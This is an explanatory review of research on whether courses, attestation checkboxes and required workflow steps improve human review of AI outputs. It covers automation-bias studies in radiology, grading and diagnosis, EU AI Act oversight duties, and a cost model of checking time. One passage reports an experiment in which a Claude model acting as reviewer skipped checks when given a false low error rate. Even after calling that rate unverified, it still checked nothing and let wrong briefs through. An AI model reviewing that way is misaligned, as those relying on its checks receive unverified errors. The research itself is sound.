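# Do training programmes and checkbox workflows improve human review of AI outputs?

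## What human review of AI outputs is and what is done to improve it

In human review of AI outputs, a person accepts, corrects or rejects what an AI system has produced before anyone uses it. Radiologists review software's readings of scans, programmers review generated code, lawyers review drafted briefs, and some teachers now review marks that a program proposes. Organisations rely on these reviewers to stop wrong outputs. When an organisation doubts that its reviewers do this, it usually adds a mandatory course, a signed or ticked statement that the check took place, or an extra step that the software requires before approval. There is only patchy evidence on how far any of these measures increases the number of errors that reviewers catch.

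### Four results of a review, and how to count them

Suppose a grading program proposes a mark of 5 out of 10 for a pupil's exercise, and a teacher reviews it. A list beside the exercise shows that four of the five answers are right, so the fair mark is 8. If the teacher changes the 5 to an 8, that is a correct rejection. If she keeps the 5, that is a missed error, meaning a wrong AI output that the reviewer accepts. If the program had proposed 8, keeping it would have been a correct acceptance and changing it a false correction.

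Some real reviews don't fit neatly into these four boxes. A teacher who raises the 5 to a 6 has noticed a problem but restored only one of the three missing points. When outputs are numbers, researchers therefore often measure how far the reviewed number still is from the correct one. When outputs are simply right or wrong, counting the four results is enough, and the counts show why some popular measures of review quality are misleading. The table compares three imaginary reviewers who each handle 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong.

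| Reviewer | Correct acceptances | False corrections | Correct rejections | Missed errors | Accuracy (share of right decisions) | Share of errors caught | Escaped-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| B | 945 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 97% | 50% | 2.5% |
| C | 890 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 93% | 80% | 1% |

Reviewer A approves everything unread and gets 95% of decisions right because 95% of the outputs were fine. Reviewer C catches four in five errors but has the lowest accuracy of the three. All three may have completed the same course, so a 100% completion rate is consistent with all three results.

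The escaped-error rate, the share of all reviewed outputs that are wrong and still go into use, is closer to what an organisation cares about. But it depends on the AI system as well as the reviewer, because it equals the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer misses. For reviewer C, it is 5% times 20%, or 1%. Reviewer A would also have a rate of 1%, without checking anything, if the system erred in only 1% of cases. The rate can therefore fall because the software has improved, even if the checking has not changed.

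Judging the checking itself requires both the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches and the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils (about 6% for C and 0.5% for B). Which reviewer is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. C misses 40 fewer errors than A but makes 60 more false corrections, so C is the better choice if a missed error does more than one and a half times as much harm as a false correction. Against B, the threshold is about 3.7 times. Missed errors may well be that harmful in a cancer clinic, but perhaps not in a school marking weekly quizzes. Both figures also require somebody to know which outputs were wrong. In daily work nobody knows this unless a second person repeats the check or the organisation plants known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the queue.

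### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking the evidence oneself. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) divide the resulting errors into two types. An error of commission is acting on a wrong suggestion without verifying it, as the teacher who keeps the 5 does. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alert, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software did not mark.

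Reviewers can be much less accurate when an AI suggestion is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

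These numbers are more useful as history than as evidence about current practice. The suggestions came from a purported AI system with a far higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate. The numbers also compare cases with right and wrong advice, so they don't show how the same readers would have done on the same images with no advice. In a later study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 cases with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers' share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3% with it, while very experienced readers' share stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on 30 ratings, so the reassuring result for the very experienced readers is weak evidence.

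Eye-tracking suggests that radiologists miss more cancers when the AI has missed them partly because they look less at the images. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on another reader study by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, says median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. In those cases, the radiologists' eyes also fixed on the images less often and for less time. This is a different problem from noticing a cancer and then deferring to the AI.

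Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of giving good advice too little weight. This gets less attention, but it also harms patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the clinical trials. In a Swedish screening trial it describes, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%, benefits that would have been lost if readers had ignored the software.

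Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues measured such underuse in the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025). They recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past chest X-ray cases and varied what each one saw: the image alone, the image with an AI program's probabilities for each disease, the image with the patient's clinical history, or all three. They judged the diagnoses against the combined opinion of five senior chest radiologists. Seeing the clinical history improved the average diagnosis, but seeing the program's predictions did not, even though those predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the participants.

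To explain this, the economists compared the readers with an ideal one who combines evidence by the rules of probability. In simplified form, such a reader updates as follows:

log-odds of disease = log-odds from the base rate + *b* × (AI evidence) + *d* × (own evidence)

If the two sources are independent, *b* and *d* should both equal 1. A reader shows automation bias if *b* is too high relative to *d*, and what Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect if it is too low. The radiologists in their study moved towards the program's predictions, but not far enough. They also mistakenly treated the program's evidence as separate from their own, although the two overlap because both come from the same X-ray. Suppose one shadow on the image leads the program to put the odds of disease at 4 to 1, and leads the radiologist, starting from even odds, to the same figure. Multiplying the two gives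 16 to 1, which counts the same shadow twice.

In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, a radiologist who only underweights the AI's prediction still gains from seeing it, but one who double counts can do worse with the AI than without it. In their data, AI assistance did make diagnoses worse when the program was uncertain. The economists conclude that, unless training or experience can correct these errors, most cases should go to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. This casts doubt on human review as a safe default, although the program was a chest X-ray classifier from 2019 and the finding may not carry over to other tasks.

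Chen (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found that experienced tutors, like radiologists, often overrode correct AI suggestions. Any attempt to improve review therefore has to account for both missed errors and false corrections. A course that makes people more suspicious of all outputs will reduce missed errors but add false corrections, and a test that contains only wrong outputs will show only the improvement.

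### An experiment with 1,339 teachers

The grading task above comes from a recent experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*. They asked 1,339 working teachers across Greece to mark one pupil's exercise each. Every teacher saw a proposed mark of 5. For about half, the exercise had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, so the proposal was too harsh. For the rest, it had only one right answer and deserved a 2, so the proposal was too lenient. The researchers also randomly labelled the proposal as coming from either a colleague or an algorithm. Nothing else differed, and every teacher could see from the list which answers were correct.

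When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they believed the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.59 points away if it was labelled as AI. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, county and subject raises the difference to 0.30 points, which gives the reported 22% larger gap (the raw difference is about 14%). When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, with average distances of 1.93 points for a colleague's mark and 1.81 for the algorithm's. The lenient estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval (−0.63 to +0.41) includes effects as large as the one for harsh marks. A test on both groups together gives better evidence of a real asymmetry, because it found that the AI label had a significantly greater effect on harsh marks than on lenient ones.

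The gap under the *human* label deserves as much attention as the 22%. The proposed mark was three points off, and teachers, with the right and wrong answers listed in front of them, still left an average gap of 1.4 points when a colleague had been too harsh and 1.9 when a colleague had been too lenient. Some of this may reflect honest disagreement about what a half-good exercise is worth, but most of the uncorrected error was present even when the mark was attributed to a colleague, and the AI label added to it in only one direction.

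Goulas and colleagues also found that the extra deference to harsh AI marks appeared among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technological skill highly. It was close to zero among older teachers and science teachers. They advise caution because the intervals for some of these groups overlap, but there is no sign here that familiarity with technology makes someone a better reviewer. In a follow-up questionnaire, teachers' views of the grader's competence accounted for roughly 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. This is suggestive at best, because teachers answered the questionnaire after marking and may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit the marks they had just given.

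The experiment is useful for working out how to improve review because it rules out one common explanation for poor review, that reviewers lack the knowledge to see the error. But these reviewers had little reason to care, because the pupil was hypothetical, the survey took a median of seven minutes, and the only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity.

### Training, attestation and required steps

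Training is meant to change what reviewers know and expect. A course can describe the mistakes a system typically makes, explain automation bias, or have people practise on cases with known answers. Megalokonomou, who co-wrote the Greek study, argues in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is now developing a programme to show them this. General courses warrant some caution, since Sánchez's review includes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed erroneous advice.

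An attestation is a signed or ticked statement by the reviewer that a check was done. It is meant to motivate reviewers by reminding them, as they approve an output, that they are now responsible for it, and by leaving a record that others can hold against them. That is why it appeals to courts that have received filings with invented citations. It does not teach reviewers how to check. In the grading example, it would be a box reading "I have checked this mark against the pupil's answers", which the teacher could tick in a second without having checked.

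Required steps control the order of the work. The software will not release the output until the reviewer has ticked off a checklist item, written a reason, or recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. A Greek teacher who had to enter her own mark before seeing the 5 could not have based her mark on it. A field asking how many of the five answers were right would presumably have helped too, if teachers had counted the correct answers to fill it in.

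One argument applies to all three measures. How carefully people check may depend mainly on their circumstances: how much time they have to check each output, how rarely they come across an error, and how much a missed error harms them through sanction, reputation or conscience. A two-hour course doesn't change the daily quota. A checkbox makes a missed error worse for the reviewer only if somebody later examines the review. A required step may leave less time for checking. If the argument is right, an organisation can introduce all three measures without changing its escaped-error rate. But a step that forces an independent judgement changes what the reviewer does even when pay, workload and error rates stay the same, so the argument is not obviously right.

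### What European law asks of reviewers and their employers

Many organisations adopt these measures because a regulator expects them to. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places three relevant duties on providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use them. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the wording of one duty and the timetable of the other two when it took effect on 27 July 2026.

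Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of AI systems generally. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission wanted to drop this duty for companies altogether, but Parliament and the member states kept a weaker version, under which companies must take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justify the change by the burden on smaller firms and by the view that a strict duty does not suit every kind of provider and deployer. In practice, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), a company should document its training and awareness programmes but need not certify that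 any individual is competent. A company can thus meet the duty with attendance records, even though attendance figures could not distinguish between reviewers A, B and C.

Articles 14 and 26 set stricter requirements than Article 4, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include certain uses in hiring, education and law enforcement. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This includes enabling overseers to understand a system's limits, to override or disregard its output, and to remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The words "authority" and "support" could be read to cover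 whether a reviewer has enough time. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

The Omnibus kept the competence requirement but delayed its start date. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as lifts or medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

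## What decides how long a reviewer checks

Whether a course or a checkbox can help depends on how reviewers decide when to stop checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models that decision as a trade-off between time spent checking now and time spent later repairing the damage from missed errors. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total keeps checking for as long as another minute saves more than a minute of expected repair time. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and its model is simple, but it shows what a course, an attestation or a required step would have to change to work.

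### From the cost of a missed error to a checking time

Suppose that an AI output is wrong with probability *q*. If it contains an error, the reviewer finds it within *V* minutes with probability

1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, a five-minute check catches 63% of errors, a ten-minute check 86% and a fifteen-minute check 95%. Put another way, every three and a half minutes of checking halves the chance that an error is still hidden. Lijo takes this curve from B. O. Koopman, who set it out in a 1946 report on search for the US Navy. It suits someone who looks steadily but has no better idea, as time goes on, of where the error might be.

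A found error costs *R* minutes to repair. A missed one costs *c* minutes, which is more than *R*. The expected total for one output is then

*V* + *qR* + *q*(*c* − *R*)e^(−*V*/κ)

*V* is the time spent checking, *qR* is the time repairs would take if the reviewer caught every error, and the remaining term is the extra time added by the errors the reviewer misses.

One more minute of checking always costs one minute. What it saves is the chance that an error is present and still hidden, *q*e^(−*V*/κ), times the chance of finding it in that minute, roughly 1/κ, times the saving from finding it, *c* − *R*. The reviewer should stop when this product has fallen to one minute, which happens when the chance of a hidden error reaches

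*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*)

Solving for the checking time gives

*V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†) if *q* is above *q*†, and *V* = 0 otherwise.

The best checking time can be zero because a hidden error is most likely at the start, which makes the first minute of checking the most productive. If that minute saves less than a minute of later work on average, no later minute will do better, and the reviewer should approve the output unread. With Lijo's example values of κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600 (a missed error that takes ten hours to undo), *q*† is 5/590, or about 0.85%, so a reviewer who believes that the system errs less often than this has no reason to check.

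It also follows that, above the threshold, the escaped-error rate doesn't depend on how good the AI is. With the same values, a reviewer who knows the true error rate would check for 17.8 minutes if the system erred 30% of the time, 8.9 minutes at 5% and 50 seconds at 1%, and the escaped-error rate would be 0.85% in all three cases. Better software would shorten the checking, but it would lower the escaped-error rate only once it was good enough for reviewers to stop checking. This prediction assumes that people adjust their effort perfectly, and Lijo has no data on people to support it.

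The reviewer decides how long to check based on the error rate she *believes* the system has. If she thinks it errs *m* times less often than it does, and still checks a little, she spends κ ln *m* fewer minutes checking and lets *m* times as many errors through. With κ = 5 and a belief that is ten times too optimistic, Lijo calculates that she appears about 12 minutes faster per task but causes a net loss of 33.5 minutes once the additional errors are counted. A belief ten times too pessimistic loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo concludes that it is better to be too suspicious than too trusting. But the model leaves out false corrections, so its suspicious reviewer wastes time but never makes a correct output wrong. Real reviewers sometimes do, as shown by the radiologists and tutors who overrode correct AI advice.

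### Where training, attestation and required steps enter

Training can change the believed error rate, and it may also lower κ if the course teaches people where a particular system tends to go wrong. A changed belief affects checking only if it crosses a threshold, and a general warning may not be specific enough to make it do so. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of these, 70% already thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check its output at least some of the time. The respondents were members of the public describing their own habits, so the figures are weak evidence about professional reviewers. "Sometimes" could also mean one output in 200 or one in 20, and with Lijo's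 values the first rate leads to no checking and the second to nine minutes of it.

An attestation is meant to make a missed error worse for the reviewer. In Lijo's model, *c* is the whole downstream cost of a missed error, whoever bears it, and the worker takes all of it into account. A reviewer who bears only part of that cost may weigh only that part, so predictions of what she will do should replace *c* with her private cost of a missed error.

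Required steps can lower κ, for instance by putting the source passage next to each claim the reviewer has to confirm. They can also force a minimum *V*. If the software locked the "approve" button for three minutes and κ were 5, a reviewer who spent those three minutes searching would catch 45% of errors. The model fits less well when the reviewer makes her own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, because she then compares two answers instead of searching through one. This is roughly equivalent to spending a fixed amount of time doing the task herself, followed by a very small κ for any error that makes the two answers differ.

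### A worked example

The following example uses Lijo's formulas but is not Lijo's own. An AI system gets 5% of its outputs wrong, and a found error takes 10 minutes to repair. The reviewer believes the error rate is 0.5% before training and knows it is 5% afterwards. The table shows what she does if a missed error loses her 600 or 60 minutes and finding an error takes an average of 5 or 2 minutes.

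| Private cost of a missed error (*c*) | Average time to find an error (κ) | Believed error rate | Threshold (*q*†) | Checking time | Escaped-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 min | 5 min | 0.5% | 0.85% | none | 5% |
| 600 min | 5 min | 5% | 0.85% | 8.9 min | 0.85% |
| 60 min | 5 min | 0.5% | 10% | none | 5% |
| 60 min | 5 min | 5% | 10% | none | 5% |
| 60 min | 2 min | 0.5% | 4% | none | 5% |
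| 60 min | 2 min | 5% | 4% | 27 sec | 4% |

Training takes a reviewer from approving everything unread to catching 83% of errors when she would lose 600 minutes by missing one. If she would lose only 60 minutes, the same course doesn't change how she reviews. She has learned the true error rate and would pass a test on it, but a 5% chance of an error is still too small to make checking worth her time.

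Making errors easier to find helps the low-stakes reviewer a little, and only if she has had the training. With κ reduced to 2 minutes, she checks for 27 seconds and catches one error in five. If she still believed the error rate was 0.5%, she wouldn't use the easier check at all. For the high-stakes reviewer, the same improvement would cut checking from 8.9 to 5.4 minutes and also reduce escaped errors to 0.34%.

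An attestation would have to be quite strong to make the trained reviewer check. With κ back at 5, she starts to check only if her private loss from a missed error is more than 110 minutes. An attestation that raised this loss from 60 to 100 minutes would therefore have no effect. If it raised the loss to 200 minutes, she would check for just over three minutes, and the escaped-error rate would fall to 2.6%.

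The organisation may want far more checking than the reviewer does. Suppose a missed error loses the organisation 600 minutes, only 60 of them hers. If she approves everything, the expected loss is 30 minutes per output. If she checked each output for 8.9 minutes, the total would be about 14 minutes, including her time and the repairs. She skips the check because it takes up her time and mostly benefits others.

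All these stakes are invented, so the example can't show whether a real reviewer is closer to 60 minutes or to 600. *c* also includes conscience and professional pride as well as fear of punishment. For a nurse who would be ashamed to miss a wrong dose, *c* may be several hundred minutes even if nobody would ever trace the mistake to her. This makes the model hard to refute from observation alone, because one can explain almost any checking time afterwards by choosing a *c* that fits.

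### How much depends on the formulas

The exact numbers depend on the exponential curve. When Lijo replaced it with curves on which the rate of finding errors rises or falls over time, the logarithmic rule no longer held, and the escaped-error rate varied with the quality of the AI. But whatever the curve, a reviewer who believes the error rate is lower never checks longer and never misses fewer errors. The direction of the effects in the table is therefore more reliable than the figures of 8.9 minutes and 27 seconds.

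The formulas also assume that an output has at most one error that matters, that repairs always succeed, and that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check. If she instead stops as soon as she finds an error, the escaped-error rate is no longer quite constant. With a threshold of 0.85%, it is 0.84% when the AI errs 2% of the time and 0.60% when it errs 30% of the time, so a better system lets slightly more errors through. Some outputs are also short enough to check completely, such as a brief with nine figures that a reviewer can compare with their sources, but the exponential curve always leaves some chance of a miss. A reviewer with a fixed quota may not be free to choose the best checking time.

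### Whether people and AI reviewers check like this

Drury and Chi (1995) tested a related idea in *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*. Ten students inspected printed circuit boards for faults, and the researchers varied the share of faulty boards and the costs. The students searched systematically and stopped after one or two complete scans of the board, which was optimal in the researchers' economic model. However, when the students had only one type of fault to look for, their search time depended on which type it was, but not on the share of faulty boards or the costs. In Lijo's terms, κ mattered, while *q* and *c* did not. Someone who works in whole scans may have good reason to make the same number of them across a range of stakes, so this isn't a clear refutation, but it is a reason to doubt that people adjust their checking minute by minute.

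*Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001) describes ten people on a harder task, finding possible defects and then deciding which were real. They responded to probabilities and costs when deciding whether something was a defect, but they often fell back on simpler rules, such as always stopping after one scan or rejecting everything they had found. If reviewers of AI outputs behave like this, a course that corrects their beliefs could change how they judge a suspicious passage without making them look for longer. Both experiments are small, and neither involved AI.

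In more recent studies with AI, effort does respond to incentives and beliefs. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) reports maze experiments where task difficulty and pay both affected how far people followed wrong AI advice. In an online experiment for *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked participants to judge whether statements were true, with predictions from GPT-4o. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, as they should if a confident AI is less likely to be wrong. But the reduced effort only slightly affected the quality of their own judgement, so shorter checks do not always lead to many more missed errors.

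If a system shows how confident it is in each prediction, the reviewer can estimate an error rate for each case instead of one for the whole queue. In the model, this can matter more than training. Suppose the same low-stakes reviewer, with *c* = 60 and κ = 5, has 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. If she can't tell them apart, she checks none and all 50 errors escape. If the system flags 200 outputs as uncertain and these include 46 of the errors, the error rate among flagged outputs is 23%. That is above her threshold of 10%, so she spends about four minutes on each flagged output and skips the rest. The number of errors that escape falls from 50 to 24, although neither the stakes nor the difficulty of finding an error has changed. The calculation assumes that the flags are informative and that she knows how informative they are.

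The reviewer in Lijo's own experiment was an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and there were no human participants. The model checked short financial briefs containing nine figures each, and Lijo placed a wrong figure in some of them. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

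When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either no lines or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of them, and from 10% upwards it checked every line in all of them. The formula predicts a gradual increase, so this result supports the threshold more than the logarithm. Partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

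In the part of the experiment most relevant to training, Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of briefs were wrong when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer then made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, it let none through. The false belief saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked at a line that exposed it, so errors got through only because it had not looked at those lines.

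In another 40 reviews, Lijo kept the same false rate in the instructions but added a warning to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified. In 26 of these, the reviewer model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out wrong. This looks much like training that teaches people to say the right things about AI without changing what they do. It is weak evidence about people, though, because the model was given its costs and calculated from them, whereas human reviewers rarely know their costs and may not calculate at all. Lijo also tested only one reviewer model, and another Claude model helped to run the experiment and draft the paper.

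### When the reviewer could do the work herself

Many reviewers can also choose not to use the AI. A lawyer can write the brief herself, let the AI write it and check the result, or let the AI write it and file it unread. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice. Its condition for checking has the same form as Lijo's. The worker checks only if the chance that the AI is wrong, multiplied by her net gain from fixing an error and by the speed at which checking finds errors, outweighs the effort. Unlike Lijo's model, this one gives the worker and the institution separate stakes from the start. Delegation can therefore be good for the worker and bad for her employer even if she is rational and knows exactly how reliable the AI is.

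In the model of Huang and colleagues, workers can do the job by hand instead of using the AI, and a worker who checks badly may do so because she knows she would miss the AI's mistakes. If a course makes her a slightly better checker, she may switch to the AI before she is good enough for the switch to benefit her employer. With the paper's illustrative values, raising one efficient worker's checking skill from 0.34 to 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1, lowers her success rate from 75% to about 74%. The loss is small and further training would reverse it, but better checking skills don't guarantee better results. A more capable AI can do harm in the same way if it leads people who check poorly to stop doing the work themselves.

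Huang and colleagues say their paper doesn't estimate the size of these effects. They show how to fill in the model using data from one clinician in the earlier chest X-ray experiment. With AI, the clinician got 39.5% of the 38 cases fully right, one case more than the AI alone, which got 36.8%.

The paper also considers an employer who can observe how much a worker checks and pays her for it. In the paper's example, this payment makes it more common for workers to delegate to AI and check its output, and it narrows the range of workers for whom AI lowers the quality of the work.

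## What training changes in reviewers' behaviour

Employers use "training" for several activities, and each could change a different part of how someone checks. Information and warnings about the system's mistakes, perhaps including how often it makes them, can change the error rate a reviewer expects. Skill training makes people better at the task, such as reading X-rays, or at using the tool, such as writing prompts. Someone who knows the task well should find errors faster, but someone who has only become good with the tool may just trust it more. In practice with errors, trainees work through some wrong outputs and then find out which ones they accepted. This could correct their idea of how common errors are and show them where to look.

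If Lijo's model is roughly right, training should help most when people have the time and a reason to check but are mistaken about the system. Volunteers in an experiment usually have the time, and they know a researcher will look at their answers. The same course may therefore work better in the laboratory than in a busy office.

### Physicians who followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training

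*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically. The course must have included hands-on practice, because the entry rules on Find Trial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis* required it. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it doesn't prove that AI courses don't work, though it is easy to misread that way.

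Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional references, or both. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw the recommendations unaltered, while the other half saw a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. Three physicians who did not know the participants' groups scored the answers. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported and contradicted them, for their final choice and for sensible next steps.

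Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with altered advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the final diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted gap of 18.3 points. These averages seem to cover all six cases, including the three where both groups got the same sound advice. If the groups did about equally well on those three, the loss on the altered cases was closer to 28 points than 14.

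That is a large loss for people who had just spent 20 hours on the subject. But every physician in the trial had taken the course, and only the errors were assigned at random, so the trial measured how wrong advice affects trained physicians, not whether the course helped them. If untrained physicians would have lost 30 points overall from the same errors, the course prevented more than half of the damage. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost only 8, it made things worse. The result is equally consistent with all three possibilities. It does show that automation bias can persist after a fairly long course, so a certificate is not enough to assure an employer that reviews are careful.

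Measuring the course's effect would require four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each given either sound or altered advice. The effect would be the difference between how much altered advice reduced performance among untrained physicians and among trained ones. A follow-up trial of on-screen cues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, can't measure this either, because all 72 of its physicians also had AI training.

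Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the trial on other grounds. They argue that wrong information from any source lowers diagnostic scores, so a lower score after wrong advice from ChatGPT need not reflect a special deference to machines. A mistaken referral letter might have lowered scores as much. The comparison group also had correct advice in every case, so part of the 14-point difference may come from lacking good advice rather than from following bad advice. To isolate automation bias, one group would have to receive the same wrong recommendations from a human colleague. The Greek grading experiment made that comparison, and most of the error that teachers left uncorrected also remained when the source was labelled as human.

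This is a good objection to the trial's title, but it matters less to a hospital, because a wrong diagnosis that a trained physician fails to catch does the same harm whether she deferred to a machine or would have believed the same advice from anyone.

### Telling people that the system makes mistakes

The simplest form of training is a one-sentence warning. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that randomised the warning, so the results directly measure its effect.

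In the first experiment, 175 university students imagined they were clinicians looking for a fictional rare disease. Each image showed dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined whether the patient was ill. After showing in practice that they could apply this rule, the students classified 60 images, each with a suggestion from a supposed AI system displayed above it. The suggestion was wrong for ten images, always those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. The students then classified 25 images without AI. One group had read at the start that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and the third had read nothing about accuracy.

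Students who knew about the 20% made fewer errors on the ten affected images than students who didn't, but the difference was clear only on the last five. The uninformed students followed the AI more and more as the task went on, while the warned students stayed about as cautious as they had been at the beginning. The warning seems to have helped more by keeping students from growing more reliant on the AI than by making them check more carefully from the first image.

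Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising an AI's risk of error rather than its accuracy. Their first experiment supports this only weakly, because students who read "20% wrong" did not differ significantly from those who read "80% correct". After the AI was removed, no two groups differed significantly on the 40/60 images, and the warning had no detectable effect on how students classified new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

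Another of their results does not fit well with the idea that warnings work by correcting people's beliefs. After the task, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. It had been wrong on 17% of the assisted images. The uninformed group came closest, with an average guess of 22%, compared with 27% in the "20% wrong" group and 35% in the "80% correct" group. Yet the uninformed group had followed the bad advice most. The question came at the end, so they may have learned the error rate too late to use it. Another possibility is that reviewers can know roughly how often a system fails but not think of it when judging a particular suggestion.

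The second experiment compared 100 people who read a general warning about AI errors and biases with 98 who did not. Although the warning gave no percentages, it also made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone. The third experiment, with 243 participants, added a group that had no AI. The warning again gave some protection, but people could already do the task well, and even those who were warned made more errors with the unreliable AI than people who worked without it.

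These experiments gave the warning immediately before the work, whereas a yearly course can come months before it. The first experiment's error counts also came only from images the AI got wrong, so they can't show whether warned students rejected good suggestions. They may have, since Vicente and Matute describe earlier experiments by Kim and Song in which participants trusted an AI less and accepted fewer of its recommendations after reading about its performance, whether it was described as 80% accurate or 20% wrong.

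### Teaching people about automation bias

A course can also teach reviewers about the mistakes they are likely to make. Linda Skitka, a psychologist who studied automation bias with Kathleen Mosier and others, tested this in the 1990s with a simplified flight simulator. Her report to NASA's Ames Research Center, *Automation*, describes the experiment, which later appeared in a journal as *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

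The 144 students flew either alone or in pairs. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and an automated aid alerted them when something needed a response. The aid missed six events that needed action and gave six wrong directives. All the students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. In the ordinary training, the experimenters told students that they *could* check directives against the instruments. They told a second group that they *must* check them. They told a third group the same thing, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

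| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 |
| "You must verify", plus an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

The explanation cut commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary training. Instructing people to verify, without the explanation, made no statistically significant difference. Even the best group followed more than 40% of the wrong directives in the same session, with the correct reading on the screen.

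None of the training reduced omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, whichever instructions they had heard. One plausible reason is that a wrong directive can remind students of the lesson, but nothing reminds them when the aid misses an event. To catch the event, they have to keep watching the gauges while steering, and a short explanation doesn't increase how much attention they can give to both. A reviewer who has to notice what an AI summary left out faces a similar problem.

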